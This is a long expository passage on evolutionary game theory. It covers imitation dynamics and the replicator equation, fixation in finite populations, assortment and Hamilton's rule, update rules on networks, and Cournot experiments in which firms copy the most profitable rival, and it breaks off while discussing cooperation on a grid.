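A Nash equilibrium allows newcomers to tie with residents, whereas in a strict Nash equilibrium anyone who changes alone does worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that evolutionary stability is a stronger condition than the first and a weaker one than the second. In the snowdrift game, for example, each driver can shovel with probability 0.8. Shovelling and waiting then both earn 2.4, so every newcomer ties with the residents and the equilibrium is not strict. It is still evolutionarily stable, because residents do better against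 newcomers than newcomers do against each other. Residents average 1.6 against drivers who always wait, who get 0 against each other, and 2.6 against drivers who always shovel, who get 2.5 against each other.

The definition of stability covers only small groups of newcomers. In the stag hunt, hunting hare is stable against a few stag hunters, but if more than three quarters of the population switched to stag at once, stag hunters would earn more than hare hunters. In the donation game, defectors earn more than cooperators however many people cooperate. They still earn 1 more when 99% of the population cooperates.

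### From copying to the replicator equation

We need an update rule to find out how a mostly cooperative population changes over time. Fontanari (2024) starts from a simple one in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*.

1. Every player plays one game with a random partner.
2. We draw two players at random, a learner and a model, who have probably not played each other.
3. If the learner earned less than the model, the learner copies the model's strategy with probability d/Δ. Here d is the difference between their payoffs and Δ is the largest difference possible between a cooperator and a defector. Otherwise the learner changes nothing.

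In the donation game, an exploited cooperator gets −1 and the defector who exploits it gets 3, so Δ, the gap between them, is 4. The number of cooperators can change only if we draw one cooperator and one defector, and their payoffs can combine in four ways.

| Cooperator earned | Defector earned | Who switches, if they are the learner | Probability of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | cooperator | 1/4 |
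| 2 | 0 | defector | 1/2 |
| −1 | 3 | cooperator | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | cooperator | 1/4 |

Defectors sometimes switch to cooperation. This happens when a defector who met another defector compares payoffs with a cooperator who met another cooperator.

To find the average effect, let the cooperator's payoff be α and the defector's β. The learner is a cooperator and the model a defector with probability x(1 − x), and the reverse is equally likely. If β is larger, the population may lose a cooperator, with probability (β − α)/Δ. If α is larger, it may gain one, with probability (α − β)/Δ. In both cases the expected change in the number of cooperators is (α − β)/Δ. Because this is proportional to the difference in payoffs, the average over all such pairs depends only on the average payoffs of the two strategies, π_C and π_D. Each draw therefore changes the number of cooperators by an expected

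x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D)/Δ.

Let one unit of time be as many draws as there are players, so that each player is the learner once on average. In a very large population the chance deviations cancel out, and the share of cooperators changes at exactly this rate. We can remove Δ by using a unit of time Δ times as long, which gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D).

The population's average payoff is π̄ = xπ_C + (1 − x)π_D, so π_C − π̄ equals (1 − x)(π_C − π_D). The equation is therefore the same as

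dx/dt = x(π_C − π̄),

which is the replicator equation.

An earlier derivation by Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert, in *Coevolutionary Dynamics* (2005), assumed that players compare payoffs averaged over many games and sometimes copy people who earned less. Fontanari shows that neither assumption is necessary. But the probability of copying must be proportional to the payoff difference, and other update rules can lead to different equations. For example, if learners always copy another player who earned more when they compare payoffs, however small the difference, cooperation in the donation game still declines, but at the rate x(1 − x)[x² + (1 − x)²].

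### The decline from 90% cooperation

In the donation game π_C − π_D is always −c, so the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = −c x(1 − x).

The ratio of cooperators to defectors then shrinks by the same factor in every unit of time. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, give the exact solution for a population that starts with a share x₀ of cooperators:

x(t) = x₀ / (x₀ + (1 − x₀)e^(ct)).

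The table shows a population that starts with 90% cooperators. Because Δ is 4, each player is the learner an average of four times per unit of time.

| Time | Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 2.70 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.30 | 2.30 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1.65 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.07 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
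| 4 | 0.14 | −0.58 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.06 | −0.83 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The share of cooperators falls slowly at first, at a rate of 0.09, because there are few defectors to copy. It falls fastest, at 0.25, when half the population cooperates, and slows once few cooperators are left to switch. The average payoff is (b − c)x, here 2x, so it falls towards zero along with cooperation.

If everyone cooperates at the start, nothing changes, because imitators cannot copy a strategy that nobody uses. But even a tiny share of defectors eventually grows to almost the whole population. In 1980 the mathematician Ethan Akin proved more generally that all strictly dominated strategies die out under the replicator equation, as long as every strategy is present at the start.

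Some more sophisticated rules don't always eliminate dominated strategies. Suppose players compare their own strategy's expected payoff with that of every alternative, including those nobody uses, and may switch to any with a higher payoff. Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm added a slightly worse copy of "paper" to rock-paper-scissors and showed that the copy can stay in use among such players. The population can keep cycling forever. Whenever paper does well, its copy does too, and some players leaving a worse strategy switch to the copy. This doesn't help cooperation in the donation game, where the only alternative to cooperating always has a higher payoff.

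### Why selection can lower the average payoff

Copying successful people makes a population more successful if each strategy's payoff is fixed. Suppose farmers choose between two kinds of seed, and one yields 1 unit more than the other whatever the neighbours plant. If 90% of farmers use the worse seed, then under the replicator equation the share using the better seed grows at a rate of 0.09, and the average yield rises at the same rate.

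In the donation game, a player who switches to defection gains 1, but other players lose 3 between them. When 90% cooperate, switching raises the average payoff at a rate of 0.09 through the switchers' own gains and lowers it at a rate of 0.27 through the losses to others, so it falls at a net rate of 0.18. Defection always looks better because players compare their payoffs only with those of others in the population at the same time. But the gain soon disappears, and by time 2 defectors earn 1.65, less than the 1.70 that cooperators earned at the start.

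The result depends on the game. In the snowdrift game, the payoff difference π_C − π_D is 2 − 2.5x, so cooperation spreads when fewer than 80% of the population cooperate and declines when more do. The population settles at 80% cooperators, with an average payoff of 2.4, slightly below the 2.5 it would earn if everyone shovelled. In the stag hunt, the difference is 4x − 3, so everyone ends up hunting stag if more than three quarters do so at the start, and hare if fewer do.

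### Chance in a finite population

The replicator equation leaves out luck, which matters in a small population. A single cooperator might happen to find several imitators in a row, and cooperation could even take over. To calculate how likely this is, Traulsen and Hauert use a process in which a random learner compares average payoffs with one random model and copies the model with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−w(π_model − π_learner))).

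The selection strength w determines how strongly payoff differences affect who is copied. If w is 0, the learner copies the model with probability 1/2, whatever their payoffs. If w is very large, the learner almost always copies a model who earned more and almost never copies one who earned less. As long as no one introduces a new strategy, chance eventually leaves everyone with the same one. A new strategy's fixation probability is the probability that it spreads from a single player to the whole population. If w is 0, this is 1/N in a population of N players, because each player's strategy is equally likely to survive.

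In a finite population, defectors have a slightly larger payoff advantage than usual, because a cooperator cannot meet itself and so has one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector does. The advantage is c + b/(N − 1), which is about 1.03 with 100 players. When the number of cooperators changes, it is therefore γ = e^(1.03w) times as likely to fall as to rise.

Let φ_j be the probability that cooperation takes over when there are j cooperators. It must equal the average of φ_(j+1) and φ_(j−1), with γ times as much weight on the second, since a loss is γ times as likely. It follows that φ_(j+1) − φ_j is γ times φ_j − φ_(j−1). The first difference is φ₁ itself, because φ₀ is 0, and the differences must add up to 1, because cooperation has already taken over when j is 100. So

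φ₁ = 1 / (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹⁹).

The table gives the results for a population of 100.

| Selection strength w | Chance that a cooperator who compares with a defector switches | Chance that one cooperator takes over | Chance that one defector takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 50.3% | 0.57% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 52.6% | 0.0004% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 73.7% | practically zero | 64% |

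A small bias against cooperation in each comparison has a large effect because it applies at every step as cooperation spreads from one player to a hundred. When w is 0.1, the bias is less than three percentage points, but a lone cooperator's strategy takes over the population only about four times in a million.

If players very occasionally try the other strategy at random, the population spends nearly all its time in universal cooperation or universal defection and rarely switches between them. When w is 0.01, cooperation prevails about 27% of the time, compared with 50% if payoffs had no effect. When w is 0.1, it prevails about 0.004% of the time. Weak selection can therefore leave substantial cooperation in a small population, but only because payoffs then have little effect on what players do.

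Population size N matters as much as selection strength w. Traulsen and Hauert show that chance dominates if Nw is far below 1, and that the replicator equation is a good approximation if Nw is far above 1. They also simulated a different game with a dominant strategy, starting with 20% of players using it. With 100 players, separate runs soon differed widely, but with 10,000 they stayed close to the equation's predictions.

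### When cooperators meet each other more often

So far, a player's strategy has had no effect on whom they meet. Suppose instead that each player meets someone of their own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population, who may also be of their own type. *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews* (2025) describes this as a standard way to model assortment. A cooperator now meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − r)x. Their average payoffs are

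π_C = b[r + (1 − r)x] − c and π_D = b(1 − r)x.

The difference is rb − c. If players still choose whom to copy from the whole population, the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = (rb − c) x(1 − x).

Cooperation spreads if rb exceeds c. With a benefit b of 3 and a cost c of 1, r must exceed 1/3. If r is 1/2 and 10% of the population cooperates, a cooperator meets another cooperator 55% of the time and earns 0.65 on average, while a defector meets a cooperator only 5% of the time and earns 0.15. Cooperation therefore grows from 10% to 90% in about 8.8 units of time, and the average payoff rises from 0.2 to 1.8. If r is only 0.2, cooperation dies out, but at 40% of the speed it would if individuals met at random.

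Cooperators gain an advantage only if they meet cooperators more often than defectors do. Even when 90% of a well-mixed population cooperates, cooperators and defectors both meet cooperators 90% of the time, so r is 0.

### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton published the condition rb > c, now called Hamilton's rule, in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives at a cost to themselves. Here c is the cost to the helper in offspring, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* defines r as the probability that a copy of a gene from the helper and one from the recipient descend from the same ancestral copy. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for a grandparent and grandchild. A gene for giving help that costs the helper 1 and benefits the recipient by 3 can therefore spread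 if the recipients are full siblings. If they are grandchildren, the benefit would have to exceed 4.

Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour*, use a more general definition, the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates minus the probability that a defector's partner does. In the model above, this difference equals r. The economist Theodore Bergstrom developed an index of assortment for the same problem in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2003). Neither measure requires the players to be relatives. Hamilton wrote in 1975 that altruists might also settle together because they recognise one another, or because the gene that makes them altruistic also makes them prefer a certain habitat.

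Assortment is fragile when it depends on recognition. Every defector does better by meeting more cooperators, so defectors gain by imitating whatever sign cooperators use to find each other. Gauthier's proposal has the same weakness. Assortment is more secure if defectors can't easily avoid it, for instance because offspring stay near their parents or people interact only with their neighbours in a network.

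The simple form of the rule also assumes, as the donation game does, that the cost and benefit of helping don't depend on what the other player does. Suppose that two cooperators who meet each get an extra 0.5. Mutual cooperation then gives each player 2.5, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If r is 0.2, the difference between a cooperator's and a defector's average payoff is now 0.4x − 0.3, so cooperation spreads only if more than 75% of the population already cooperates. Okasha and Martens point out that biologists can make the rule rb > c exact in such cases by redefining b and c as statistical averages over the population, but others question whether the redefined rule still has much biological meaning.

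### Correlation and rational choice

With enough assortment, cooperation takes over the population even though it is strictly dominated. This is consistent with Akin's theorem, which assumes that individuals meet at random. Defection is dominant because it earns a higher payoff against any given partner, but with assortment, cooperators meet other cooperators more often than defectors do.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms connected this result to the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory, first in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994) and again in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"* (2002). When players meet at random, a strategy's expected payoff depends on how common each type of partner is in the whole population, but with assortment it depends on how common each type is among the partners of players who use that strategy. Evidential decision theory,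 which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision*, calculates the value of an action in the second way.

The same arithmetic applies to players who reason alike. In the previous section, cooperating looked better to Row if Column was more than 2/3 likely to make the same choice. At exactly 2/3, a cooperator meets a cooperator with probability 2/3, and a defector meets one with probability 1/3. The difference is 1/3, which is also the threshold for r.

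But this does not show that cooperating is rational. When r is 1/2, cooperators earn more than defectors on average, yet any cooperator would have earned 1 more by defecting against the same partner. A causal decision theorist attributes cooperators' higher earnings to better partners rather than better choices, while an evidential decision theorist takes those earnings as a reason to cooperate. The dispute cannot be settled within the model because its players do not choose their actions. Their strategies are fixed before they meet, and whatever causes the assortment has already influenced who their partner is.

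Skyrms's argument shows that predicting evolution by asking what a rational, selfish player would do can be a mistake. Okasha and Martens show how to correct the prediction in the donation game. If each player's payoff includes r times the partner's payoff, cooperation becomes dominant exactly when rb exceeds c. The calculation is the same as for a player who cares about others, with r in place of the weight a. If r is 1/2, evolution leads to the same outcome as rational choice by people who value a partner's payoff half as much as their own.

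This correction can fail when the benefit of cooperating depends on what the partner does. Skyrms considers a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 2, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 7 while the cooperator gets 1. Clones who always meet their own type have an r of 1, so cooperators get 3, defectors get 2, and cooperation takes over. But adding the partner's full payoff to each player's own gives two cooperators 6 each, two defectors 4 each, and a cooperator and a defector 8 each. The best response is then to do the opposite of one's partner, which wrongly suggests that the population will end up as a mix of cooperators and defectors.

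Okasha and Martens describe another way to adjust the payoffs, which the biologist Alan Grafen proposed in 1979. Players care only about themselves, but they evaluate each action as if their partner would do the same with probability r and would otherwise act as the partner actually does. In the donation game, this also favours cooperation exactly when rb exceeds c. We therefore cannot tell from the spread of cooperation in that game whether players behave more like people who care about others or like selfish people who expect others to act as they do. In Skyrms's example, the two adjustments give different results. Under Grafen's method, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 2, which correctly predicts that the clones will cooperate.

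## The rules by which players keep or change a strategy

The learners in the previous section each looked at one random member of the population. Other players may know the game well enough to work out what each action would earn, see only what their neighbours do and earn, or know only their own payoff. Theorists have written update rules for all of these cases, and a player in a given position may keep its strategy under one rule and change it under another.

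In this example, a cooperator has four neighbours, two of whom also cooperate. Everyone plays the donation game with each of their neighbours, takes the same action towards all of them, and adds up the payoffs. The cooperator receives 6 in total from its two cooperating neighbours and loses 1 for each of the four it helps, so it ends up with 2. Its neighbours' totals differ because they have other neighbours too. The last column shows a measure of success that several of the rules use.

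| | Strategy | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff π | Success, exp(0.1 × π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | cooperate | 2 | 2 | 1.221 |
| Neighbour A | cooperate | 3 | 5 | 1.649 |
| Neighbour B | cooperate | 1 | −1 | 0.905 |
| Neighbour C | defect | 2 | 6 | 1.822 |
| Neighbour D | defect | 1 | 3 | 1.350 |

### Rules that use knowledge of the game

Under the best response rule, a player works out what each action would earn if its neighbours kept their current actions, and chooses the one that would earn most. The player needs to know the game's payoffs and see what its neighbours do, but doesn't need to know what anyone else earned. Here the player gets 2 by cooperating and would get 6 by defecting, so it defects. In this game a player with four neighbours always earns 4 more by defecting than by cooperating, so best responders stop cooperating as soon as each has had a chance to revise.

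The neighbours may be revising their strategies too. Ye, Zino and Cao (2026), in *Awareness in collective decision-making*, distinguish synchronous updating, in which everyone revises at the same time, from asynchronous updating, in which one player revises at a time. This difference can decide whether players reach an equilibrium. In the snowdrift game, suppose both drivers are shovelling, so each one's best response is to wait. If they revise at the same time, both wait, then both shovel, and the cycle repeats forever. If only one revises, that driver waits while the other keeps shovelling, which is an equilibrium.

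Players can also make mistakes. Danku, Wang and Szolnoki (2018), in *Imitate or innovate*, use a noisy version of best response in which a player switches with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−w(π_new − π_now))),

where π_now is its present payoff, π_new is what it would earn by switching, and w is the selection strength. If w is 0.1, the cooperator in the example defects with probability 0.60. A textbook chapter, *Learning and Evolutionary Dynamics*, calls this introspection, because the player compares its payoff with one it has only imagined.

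### Rules that copy neighbours

Szabó and Fáth point out that imitation rules differ in whom a player copies and with what probability. Under imitate-the-best, a player compares its own payoff with those of all its neighbours and adopts the strategy of whoever earned most. In the example, neighbour C has the highest payoff, 6, so the player copies C and defects.

Imitate-the-best and best response agree here only because C has two cooperating neighbours. If C had only one, C would earn 3, and the highest earner would be A, who cooperates. The imitator would then keep cooperating, while a best responder would still defect. Imitation can therefore preserve cooperation where best response would not, if cooperators have enough cooperating neighbours.

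Copying can also lower the copier's payoff, because a defector who copies A does not acquire A's three cooperating neighbours. *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (2022) examines a hybrid rule called rational imitation, in which a player copies a top-earning neighbour only if the switch would not lower its own payoff. Under this rule, a defector in the donation game would never start to cooperate.

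Most models of cooperation on networks leave more to chance. They convert each payoff π into a success of F = exp(wπ), which rises with the payoff but stays positive even when the payoff is negative. Under the death-birth rule:

1. We pick a player at random, and it gives up its strategy.
2. It copies one of its neighbours, choosing neighbour j with probability F_j / ΣF, where ΣF is the total success of all its neighbours.

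The name comes from biology, where the player dies and its neighbours' offspring compete for the empty place. The player's own payoff does not affect the outcome. When w is 0.1, the neighbours' total success is 5.726, of which the two defectors account for 3.172, so the player becomes a defector with probability 3.172/5.726, or about 0.55.

The imitation (IM) rule adds the player's own strategy to the candidates. The player copies neighbour j with probability F_j / (F_own + ΣF) and otherwise keeps its strategy. The total is now 6.947, and the chance of becoming a defector falls to 0.46.

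Under pairwise comparison, the player picks one neighbour at random and copies it with probability

F_j / (F_own + F_j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w(π_j − π_own))).

Traulsen and Hauert used this function for a finite well-mixed population. Physicists know it as the Fermi function, from a formula for how particles fill energy levels. The player picks C a quarter of the time and then copies it with probability 0.60. It picks D equally often and copies it with probability 0.52, so its overall probability of becoming a defector is 0.28.

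| Rule | Payoffs that matter | Chance of becoming a defector | The same chance if w were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | all four neighbours' | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| IM | its own and all four neighbours' | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Pairwise comparison | its own and one neighbour's | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The last column shows that most of the difference between these rules is unrelated to payoffs. A player using pairwise comparison often keeps its strategy, while one using the death-birth rule always copies another player. A low chance of switching does not in itself help cooperation, because defectors are just as slow to change as cooperators. Whether cooperation spreads depends on the smaller effect of payoffs, added up over all the places where cooperators and defectors meet.

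Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, combine the three rules in one formula. A player sees s of its neighbours and gives its own strategy and payoff a weight θ. It copies neighbour j, if j is one of those it sees, with probability

(1 − θ)F_j / [(1 − θ)ΣF + θsF_own],

where ΣF now covers only the neighbours it sees. If it sees all of them and θ is 0, this is the death-birth rule. If it sees all d of them and θ is 1/(d + 1), every candidate counts equally and this is the IM rule. If it sees one and θ is 1/2, this is pairwise comparison. If it sees one and θ is 0, it copies that neighbour whatever the neighbour earned, and cooperation rises or falls by luck alone.

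People often belong to several groups at once, such as a workplace and a club. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes imitation rules for such players by how many of their groups they sample and how many members they consult in each. A player who consults one person in each of four groups sees as many payoffs as one who consults four people in a single group, but from a wider range of situations.

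The textbook chapter *Our very first model* describes an easy mistake in simulating copying, which is to let players revise their strategies one after another once everyone has played. For example, Ann, a cooperator who earned 2, switches to defection. Ben revises next, sees that Ann earned more than he did, and copies her defection, although she earned her 2 by cooperating. The chapter avoids this by having all players choose their new strategies first and then adopt them at the same time.

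### Rules that use only the player's own payoff

A player that can't see what others earn can still judge whether its own payoff is good enough. Under an aspiration rule, it tends to keep its strategy if its payoff exceeds its aspiration level and to switch otherwise. With an aspiration level of 1, the cooperator in the example would be satisfied with its payoff of 2 and tend to go on cooperating. With a level of 3, it would probably switch to defection, whatever its neighbours earned. A defector earning 2 would also be dissatisfied at that level and would probably switch to cooperation.

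### Why anyone should imitate

Because copying takes less knowledge and thought than best response, *Equilibria, information and frustration in heterogeneous network games with conflicting preferences* (2017) calls it a much more realistic model of human decisions. Copying may still be a bad rule, however, and the economist Karl Schlag looked for a reason to follow it. His *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1996), a working paper that became a journal article in 1998, asks which rule would suit people with little information and no memory. Schlag makes four assumptions.

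- Each person repeatedly chooses among the same actions. Each action pays a random amount, with odds that don't change, and everyone knows the lowest and highest payoffs possible.
- After each round, a person sees the action and payoff of one other person. Any two people are equally likely to see each other.
- People forget earlier rounds. They also face many such problems and can't tell them apart, so they need one rule for all of them.
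- They want a rule that never lowers their expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the odds. They work out this expectation as if they had just taken the place of a random member of the population.

A rule of never switching meets the last requirement but does not improve payoffs. Schlag proves that under any rule that meets it, people change actions only by copying the person they observed. The proof considers a worst case in which the two actions a person has just seen are equally good and every other action pays the lowest possible amount. In that environment, a rule that sometimes tries an unseen action would lower expected payoffs.

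Copying anyone who did better can spread the worse action, because this rule takes account of who earned more but not of how much more. Suppose a safe action always yields 4, while a risky one yields 10 with probability 0.45 and 0 otherwise. The risky action is better, since it yields 4.5 on average. But when a safe player and a risky player compare results, the safe player switches with probability 0.45 and the risky player switches with probability 0.55. More people therefore move to the safe action than away from it, and in a very large population everybody ends up using it.

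Schlag's solution is proportional imitation, the rule from which Fontanari derived the replicator equation. People copy only those who earned more, with a probability equal to the payoff difference divided by the largest possible difference, here 10. The safe player now copies a winner with probability 6/10, and a loser copies the safe player with probability 4/10. Since the risky action wins with probability 0.45, the chance of a switch to it is 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, and the chance of a switch to the safe action is 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22. The difference, 0.05, equals the risky action's average advantage of 0.5 divided by 10. People see only lucky or unlucky results, but the luck averages out if they respond in proportion to payoff differences. Schlag proves that no other kind of response achieves this in every environment.

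A few other rules raise expected payoffs as fast as proportional imitation. Under one of them, a person who earned x copies whoever they see with probability (10 − x)/10, regardless of what the other person earned. Dissatisfaction alone drives the change, much as in an aspiration rule. The net movement in the example is again 0.05. Schlag prefers proportional imitation because, of these rules, it is the only one under which people never copy someone less successful, and it involves the least switching.

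*Evolution of Behavioral Rules via Context-based Imitation* (2023) reaches a similar rule by a different argument, proving that an imitation rule leads a population to settle down in every environment only if the rule is proportional. But the details change when people can observe two others instead of one. Schlag (1999), in *Which One Should I Imitate?*, finds that they must then sometimes copy the second most successful person in the sample, though less often than the most successful.

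Players are also very unlikely to switch strategies under proportional imitation. In the four-neighbour example, payoffs can range from −4 to 12, so a player who looked at one random neighbour would have only a 0.08 probability of becoming a defector.

For social dilemmas, the most important assumption is that the odds don't change. In the donation game, each action's payoff depends on how many people cooperate, and in a large well-mixed population cooperation dies out under proportional imitation, as in the previous section. Schlag extends the argument to games between two separate populations, but there the rule improves payoffs only against the opponents' current behaviour, so payoffs can still fall when copying changes the behaviour players face.

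Imitation sometimes does better than calculating the best response. Danku and colleagues simulated players on a grid who could copy a neighbour's updating rule, either imitation or best response, as well as the neighbour's strategy. When neither rule carried a payoff penalty, best response took over in most versions of the snowdrift game, but imitation was generally more successful in the stag hunt. They left out the prisoner's dilemma because players nearly always ended up defecting in it.

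### Firms that copy the most profitable rival

In the donation game, imitators in a well-mixed population end up where rational players do, but in other games they can end up somewhere worse. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Each chooses an output of at most 6. Economists call this a Cournot game, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analysed such competition in 1838.

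| | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Nash equilibrium | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| Where imitation leads | 6 | 0 | 0 | 72 |

If the firms could choose only 3 or 4, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that produced 4 while the other produced 3 would earn 20, and the other would earn 15. With the full range of outputs, the Nash equilibrium is only slightly worse for them than collusion.

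Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, considered firms that copy whichever firm made the most profit in the last round and very occasionally try something else. Suppose the firms start at the Nash equilibrium.

| | Outputs | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at equilibrium | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Firm 1 tries 5 | 5 and 4 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
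| Firm 2 copies | 5 and 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Firm 2 tries 6 | 5 and 6 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Firm 1 copies | 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Firm 1's first experiment lowers its own profit from 16 to 15, but it lowers firm 2's profit more, so firm 1 now looks like the one to copy. Both firms sell at the same price, so as long as that price is above the cost of production, the firm that sells more earns more. Copying the most profitable firm therefore means copying the largest one.

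The firms cannot easily return to lower output. If firm 1 cuts its output from 6 to 3, the price rises to 3 and its profit rises from 0 to 9. But firm 2, still producing 6, now earns 18. Firm 1 sees that its rival earned twice as much and returns to 6, whereas a best responder would have stayed at 3.

Vega-Redondo proved the general result for any number of identical firms. As experiments become rarer, price equals marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) almost all of the time. Economists call this the competitive or Walrasian outcome and usually expect it only in markets with many firms.

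The firms' losses benefit their customers. The last column of the first table gives the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. Moving from the Nash equilibrium to the competitive outcome, the two firms together lose 32 and buyers gain 40, so this is a dilemma for the firms but not for society. In other cases, nobody may gain. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extends the result to the use of common resources and to rent-seeking, in which rivals spend money competing for a prize. If the spending is pure waste, imitators who outspend one another leave everybody worse off.

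Imitators can do badly when everyone imitates, but they do well compared with opponents who use other rules. If an imitator that produces 6 faces a best responder, the best responder produces 3 and earns 9, while the imitator earns 18 and has no higher earner to copy. *Unbeatable Imitation* (2010) proves that in a broad class of games, no opponent can keep getting further ahead of a player who imitates the best. The exceptions are games that contain a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. The paper also reports an experiment in which people easily beat all of their computer opponents except the one that imitated the best.

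### Tests in the laboratory

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, tested whether people fall into this trap. In their experiment, 120 participants, most of them Berlin students, played in fixed groups of four for 40 rounds. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. Total output would be 49.5 under collusion, 79.2 at the Nash equilibrium and 99 at the competitive outcome. The experimenters varied what players knew, and gave those who knew the market a calculator that could find their best response.

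| Information about the market | Information about each rival's output and profit | Average total output, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| full | no | 82.6 |
| full | yes | 91.6 |
| a rough description | yes | 96.4 |
| none | yes | 138.9 |
| none | no | 93.6 |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison. Players in both could work out their best response, so rivals' individual results should not have mattered, but those who saw the results produced more. Players with only a rough description of the market came very close to the competitive outcome, although the average excludes one group in which a player kept choosing the maximum output.

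The last two rows are harder to interpret. Players who knew nothing about the market but could see their rivals produced so much that they lost money in almost every round, which imitation does not predict. Players who knew nothing at all could not have copied anyone, but they also produced more than the Nash output, so high output alone is not a sign of imitation.

Huck and colleagues found that, of the 24 players with full information of both kinds, 16 tended to move towards the best response and only 6 tended to copy the most profitable rival. They suspect that a few pure imitators raised the whole group's output.

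*Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2007) cites several later experiments that confirmed the link between information about rivals and fierce competition. But Huck and colleagues describe contrary evidence from an experiment by Stephen Rassenti and others, in which five firms had very unequal costs. Output never settled down, and information about rivals made no difference.

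Unequal costs are also a problem for the theory. Suppose both firms in the two-firm example produce 6, but firm 1 gets a bonus of 2 in every round. If firm 1 cuts its output to 5, it earns 7, including the bonus, while firm 2 earns 6. Firm 2 then copies the cut because it can't tell that the bonus made the difference. Apesteguia and colleagues prove that with any such advantage, however small, imitators can drift to any common level of output if they can adjust output in small enough steps.

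They then tested this on 45 students in London, who played in groups of three for 60 rounds without knowing how their payoffs arose. The students could choose outputs from 20 (the collusive level) to 40 (the competitive level), and the Nash output was 30. Average output was 34.1 when the firms were identical and 34.7 when one received a bonus. In both cases the most common choice was 40, and profits were about 40% below the Nash equilibrium level. The drift that the theory predicts did not appear. Random choices would have averaged about 30, so confusion alone does not explain the high output.

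Sixty rounds may have been too few to see where players end up. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2012) ran 1,200 four-second rounds with 72 students in California. The players did not know the payoff function but could see everyone's outputs and profits, and they changed partners after every 400 rounds. For pairs, the collusive output was 0.1 per firm, the Nash output 3 and the competitive output 6. The median output was 4.54 over the first 50 rounds, much as in the earlier experiments, but then fell straight past the Nash level to 0.28 over the last 400 rounds. Output in groups of three also fell, but less, from 3.46 to 2.08, compared with a Nash output of 2.67.

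The players seem to have changed their update rule. At first, they moved towards the highest output in the group, which was also the most profitable. Later, they moved towards the average output of their rivals, regardless of how profitable it was. They also tended to repeat changes that had raised their profit and reverse those that had lowered it. A player who raised or cut output could then expect the others to follow, so the extra profit from an increase did not last. This works much like a threat to punish defection in a repeated game, although questions at the end of the experiment showed that most players had never learned their best responses. Over the last 400 rounds, pairs earned a median of 68.5 per player per round, compared with 69 under full collusion and 40 at the Nash equilibrium.

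## When imitating neighbours lets cooperation spread

In a well-mixed population, defectors meet cooperators as often as cooperators do, so imitation spreads defection. If players meet and copy only their neighbours, cooperators tend to end up next to other cooperators, even if nobody recognises anyone. Whether this gives cooperation enough of an advantage to spread depends on the network and on details of the update rule that make almost no difference in a well-mixed population.

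### Cooperation on a grid

In 1992 the biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May put players on a large square grid. Each player takes the same action towards all eight surrounding players, and in one version it also plays against itself. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator gets T, and all other payoffs are 0. This is a borderline prisoner's dilemma, because a player who meets a defector gets 0 whether it cooperates or defects. After each round, all players update at the same time, using the imitate-the-best rule.

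Cooperation often survived. In *Games on Grids*, Nowak and Sigmund (1999) report that when T was between 1.8 and 2, the share of cooperators settled at about 32% from almost any starting pattern. Individual squares kept switching strategies, but the share hardly changed.

We can find the limits of 1.8 and 2 by comparing payoffs where blocks of cooperators and defectors meet. The counts below include the player itself.

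| Player | Cooperators it plays | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator inside a block of cooperators | 9 | 9 |
| Cooperator on a straight border | 6 | 6 |
| Defector on a straight border | 3 | 3T |
| Defector at the corner of a square block of defectors | 5 | 5T |

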